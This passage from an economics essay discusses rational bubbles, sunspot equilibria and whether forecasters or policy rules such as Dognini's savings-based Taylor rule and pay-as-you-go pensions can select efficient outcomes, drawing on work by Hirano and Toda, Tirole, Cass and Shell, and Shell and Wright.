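With 2% growth, R is 0.34, G_d is 1 and G is 1.02, so the condition holds and the price cannot equal the value of the dividends. If it did, the price would not keep growing, because the dividends do not grow, and the land would become negligible relative to people's incomes. People would then consume almost exactly what they earned, and the return on savings would fall to 0.34, an interest rate of −66%. But at a negative interest rate, a constant dividend that lasts forever has an infinite value, so the price could not have stayed small.

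This bubble is the only self-consistent price path, and it depends only on incomes and dividends. A ban on extraneous variables would allow it, but a rule that prices must equal the value of dividends would exclude it and leave no forecast. A forecaster should therefore adopt the ban and drop the rule about dividends.

The dividend rule is also hard to apply in practice, because no amount of data on past dividends could show whether a price contains a bubble. Hirano and Toda use Luigi Montrucchio's result that a price contains a bubble exactly when the sum of all future dividend yields is finite. Suppose the land's yield falls over time in the economy without growth. If it falls as 0.01/t (0.01, 0.005, 0.0033 and so on), the sum is infinite and there is no bubble. If it falls as 0.01/t² (0.01, 0.0025, 0.0011 and so on), the sum is finite and there is a bubble. The price settles near 1 in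 both cases. *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) proves more generally that when dividends and incomes grow at the same rate, such small differences can determine whether every equilibrium has a bubble or none does.

Hirano and Toda argue that their condition arises naturally. In one of their examples, the price of land is a fixed share of wages, and rents lag behind because productivity grows more slowly in the sector that uses land. They point out that agriculture's share of American employment has fallen from about 80% to below 5% over two centuries. But the condition concerns growth rates over an infinite future and an interest rate in an economy that nobody has observed. If land carried such a bubble, freeholds should cost more than leases of 700 years or more, but in Britain and Singapore they did not.

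Tirole made a similar claim about necessary bubbles in 1985. *Comment on ‘Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations’ by Jean Tirole* (2026) shows that the claim is incorrect as stated. *Global Characterization of Equilibria in Tirole's (1985) Model with a Dividend-Paying Asset* (2025) gives conditions under which a version of the model with logarithmic utility does have a single equilibrium, with a lasting bubble.

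### Steering people to the efficient path

When many bubble paths are possible, an institution can sometimes remove the bad ones. Suppose a law requires each young person to put at least 0.03 units of food into the token. The path that starts at 0.9 eventually reaches 0.036 and would have to fall to 0.012 next, below the legal minimum. The price cannot settle at 0.03 either, because young people would want to put 1 unit into a token that kept its value. Only the constant price of 1 remains, and at that price everyone voluntarily holds far more than the law requires.

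Tirole proves a similar result for his economy with capital and logarithmic utility, where an arbitrarily small requirement leads to the path with the lasting bubble. Requiring people to hold more than they would on that path is harmful because it pushes the interest rate above the efficient level.

Dognini (2026), in *Selection of Efficient Monetary Equilibria Through Aggregate Real Savings-Based Taylor Rule*, tries to do the same with interest rates. In the model, overlapping generations save in government bonds, and money serves only to carry wealth into old age. A central bank that targets inflation can control it, but will generally lead the economy to an inefficient equilibrium. In Dognini's example, exactly one target leads to the efficient equilibrium. With a lower target, no equilibrium satisfies the rule, and any higher target leads to an inefficient one.

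Dognini instead proposes raising the interest rate whenever inflation exceeds a ceiling or the young save less than a minimum share of their income. With a minimum of 10%, or 0.3 units in the token economy, the path from 0.9 would break the rule in period 3, when saving falls to 0.25. If the ceiling is not too low and the minimum not too high, at least one equilibrium satisfies the rule, and every equilibrium that does is efficient.

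The rule is more convincing as a way to identify the right equilibria than as an account of how people would reach them. Dognini assumes, without modeling the process, that the economy eventually settles after the bank revises its policy. Dognini also proves that no fixed plan for interest rates excludes any real outcome, because inflation can adjust to offset the plan. Raising the rate after saving falls will not make saving more rewarding unless people's expectations also change. Cochrane makes a similar complaint about the Taylor principle.

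### Random signals that hurt, and one that helps

Cass and Shell found that sunspots lower welfare in their economy by the usual standard, because people dislike risk. Suppose two people share 4 units of food, and a coin toss decides who gets 3 and who gets 1. Each has an average utility of (ln 3 + ln 1)/2, or 0.55. Giving each person 2 units regardless of the toss uses the same amount of food and raises utility to ln 2, or 0.69. The same argument works whenever goods are divisible and people are risk-averse, because each person prefers the average of what they would have received to the gamble.

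However, people may be unable to reach that average. Suppose everyone knows that the token has a 10% chance each period of becoming permanently worthless. It is then worth about 0.89 while it lasts, and buying it gives an expected utility of 1.32. That is worse than the 1.39 from a token that is certain to last, but much better than the 1.10 from having none. A forecaster who excluded this sunspot and announced a price of zero would remove the risk but make people worse off on average. Only the person holding the token when it fails would have been better off without it, with a utility of 0.74 instead of 1.10.

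Cass and Shell also show that whether an outcome counts as efficient depends on when one judges it. The usual standard treats a person born after the sunspot as a single individual who might have had either life. They doubt that someone who received a small share would be much consoled to hear that it would have been ample had the signal gone the other way. Under a weaker standard, which counts the two possible lives as two people, all the equilibria in their model are efficient, with or without sunspots. They do not find the usual standard compelling, but add that anyone who does should be sympathetic to government policies that offset sunspots.

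Some sunspots affect only prices. In Tirole's model, a bubble can shift at random between gold and shares while its total size stays the same. People who hold both in the same proportions as the market are fully insured, so their consumption does not change.

The averaging argument fails when goods come only in whole units. *Indivisibilities, lotteries, and sunspot equilibria* (Shell and Wright, 1993) gives an example in which two people each own half of a good that is useless unless one person has all of it. Neither can afford the other's half, so without a random signal neither gets any use from the good. If they can make trades that depend on a fair coin toss, one gives up their half on heads in exchange for the other's half on tails. Each then has an even chance of getting the whole good. Both are better off in expectation, and the loser ends up no worse off than before.

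Once this trade is possible, the outcome without the coin is no longer an equilibrium. Shell and Wright extend the argument to jobs with fixed hours, where everybody may prefer beforehand to let a random signal decide who works. A ban on extraneous variables would exclude all these arrangements. They require a market where people can trade on the signal before it arrives, which the later-born consumers in Cass and Shell's economy lack.

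### Who should judge the outcomes

If everyone in the token economy believes a forecaster, the forecaster could announce a constant price of either 0 or 1 and be right. Announcing 1 is better for every person in every generation, so the choice does not require weighing one person's interests against another's. Insisting on 0 because it is fundamental would impose a large loss just to keep the rule simple. It would not be neutral either, because the announced price affects how much every old person eats.

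Few real choices are so easy. In the model with slower growth, the interests of the asset's first owners conflict with those of everyone born later. With the token that may fail, an average gain has to be weighed against a serious loss for one person. Someone has to decide whose welfare counts and when to measure it, just as someone has to define harm before a program can pick the answer with the lowest predicted harm. A fundamentals-only rule was attractive because it seemed to spare the forecaster that judgement. It also gives people less reason to lobby the forecaster. The first owner of a useless token gains a unit of food from an announcement of 1, and would argue that the announcement was for the general good even if it wasn't.

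A government can sometimes make the judgement instead. Tirole describes bubbles as the private counterpart of national debt, because both transfer goods from the young to the old. In the token economy, a pension that takes 1 from each young person and gives 1 to each old person lets everyone eat 2 when young and 2 when old without any bubble. The pension also leaves zero as the only self-consistent forecast of the token's price. A token priced at 0.1 would have to rise to 0.111, then 0.125, and reach 1 after nine periods, when no later price would be high enough to satisfy its holder. With the pension in place, announcing a price of zero no longer makes anybody worse off.

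The government still has to know what kind of economy it is in. If people already earned 2 in each period, the same pension would leave them with 1 when young and 3 when old, lowering their utility from 1.39 to 1.10. The first old person would still gain.
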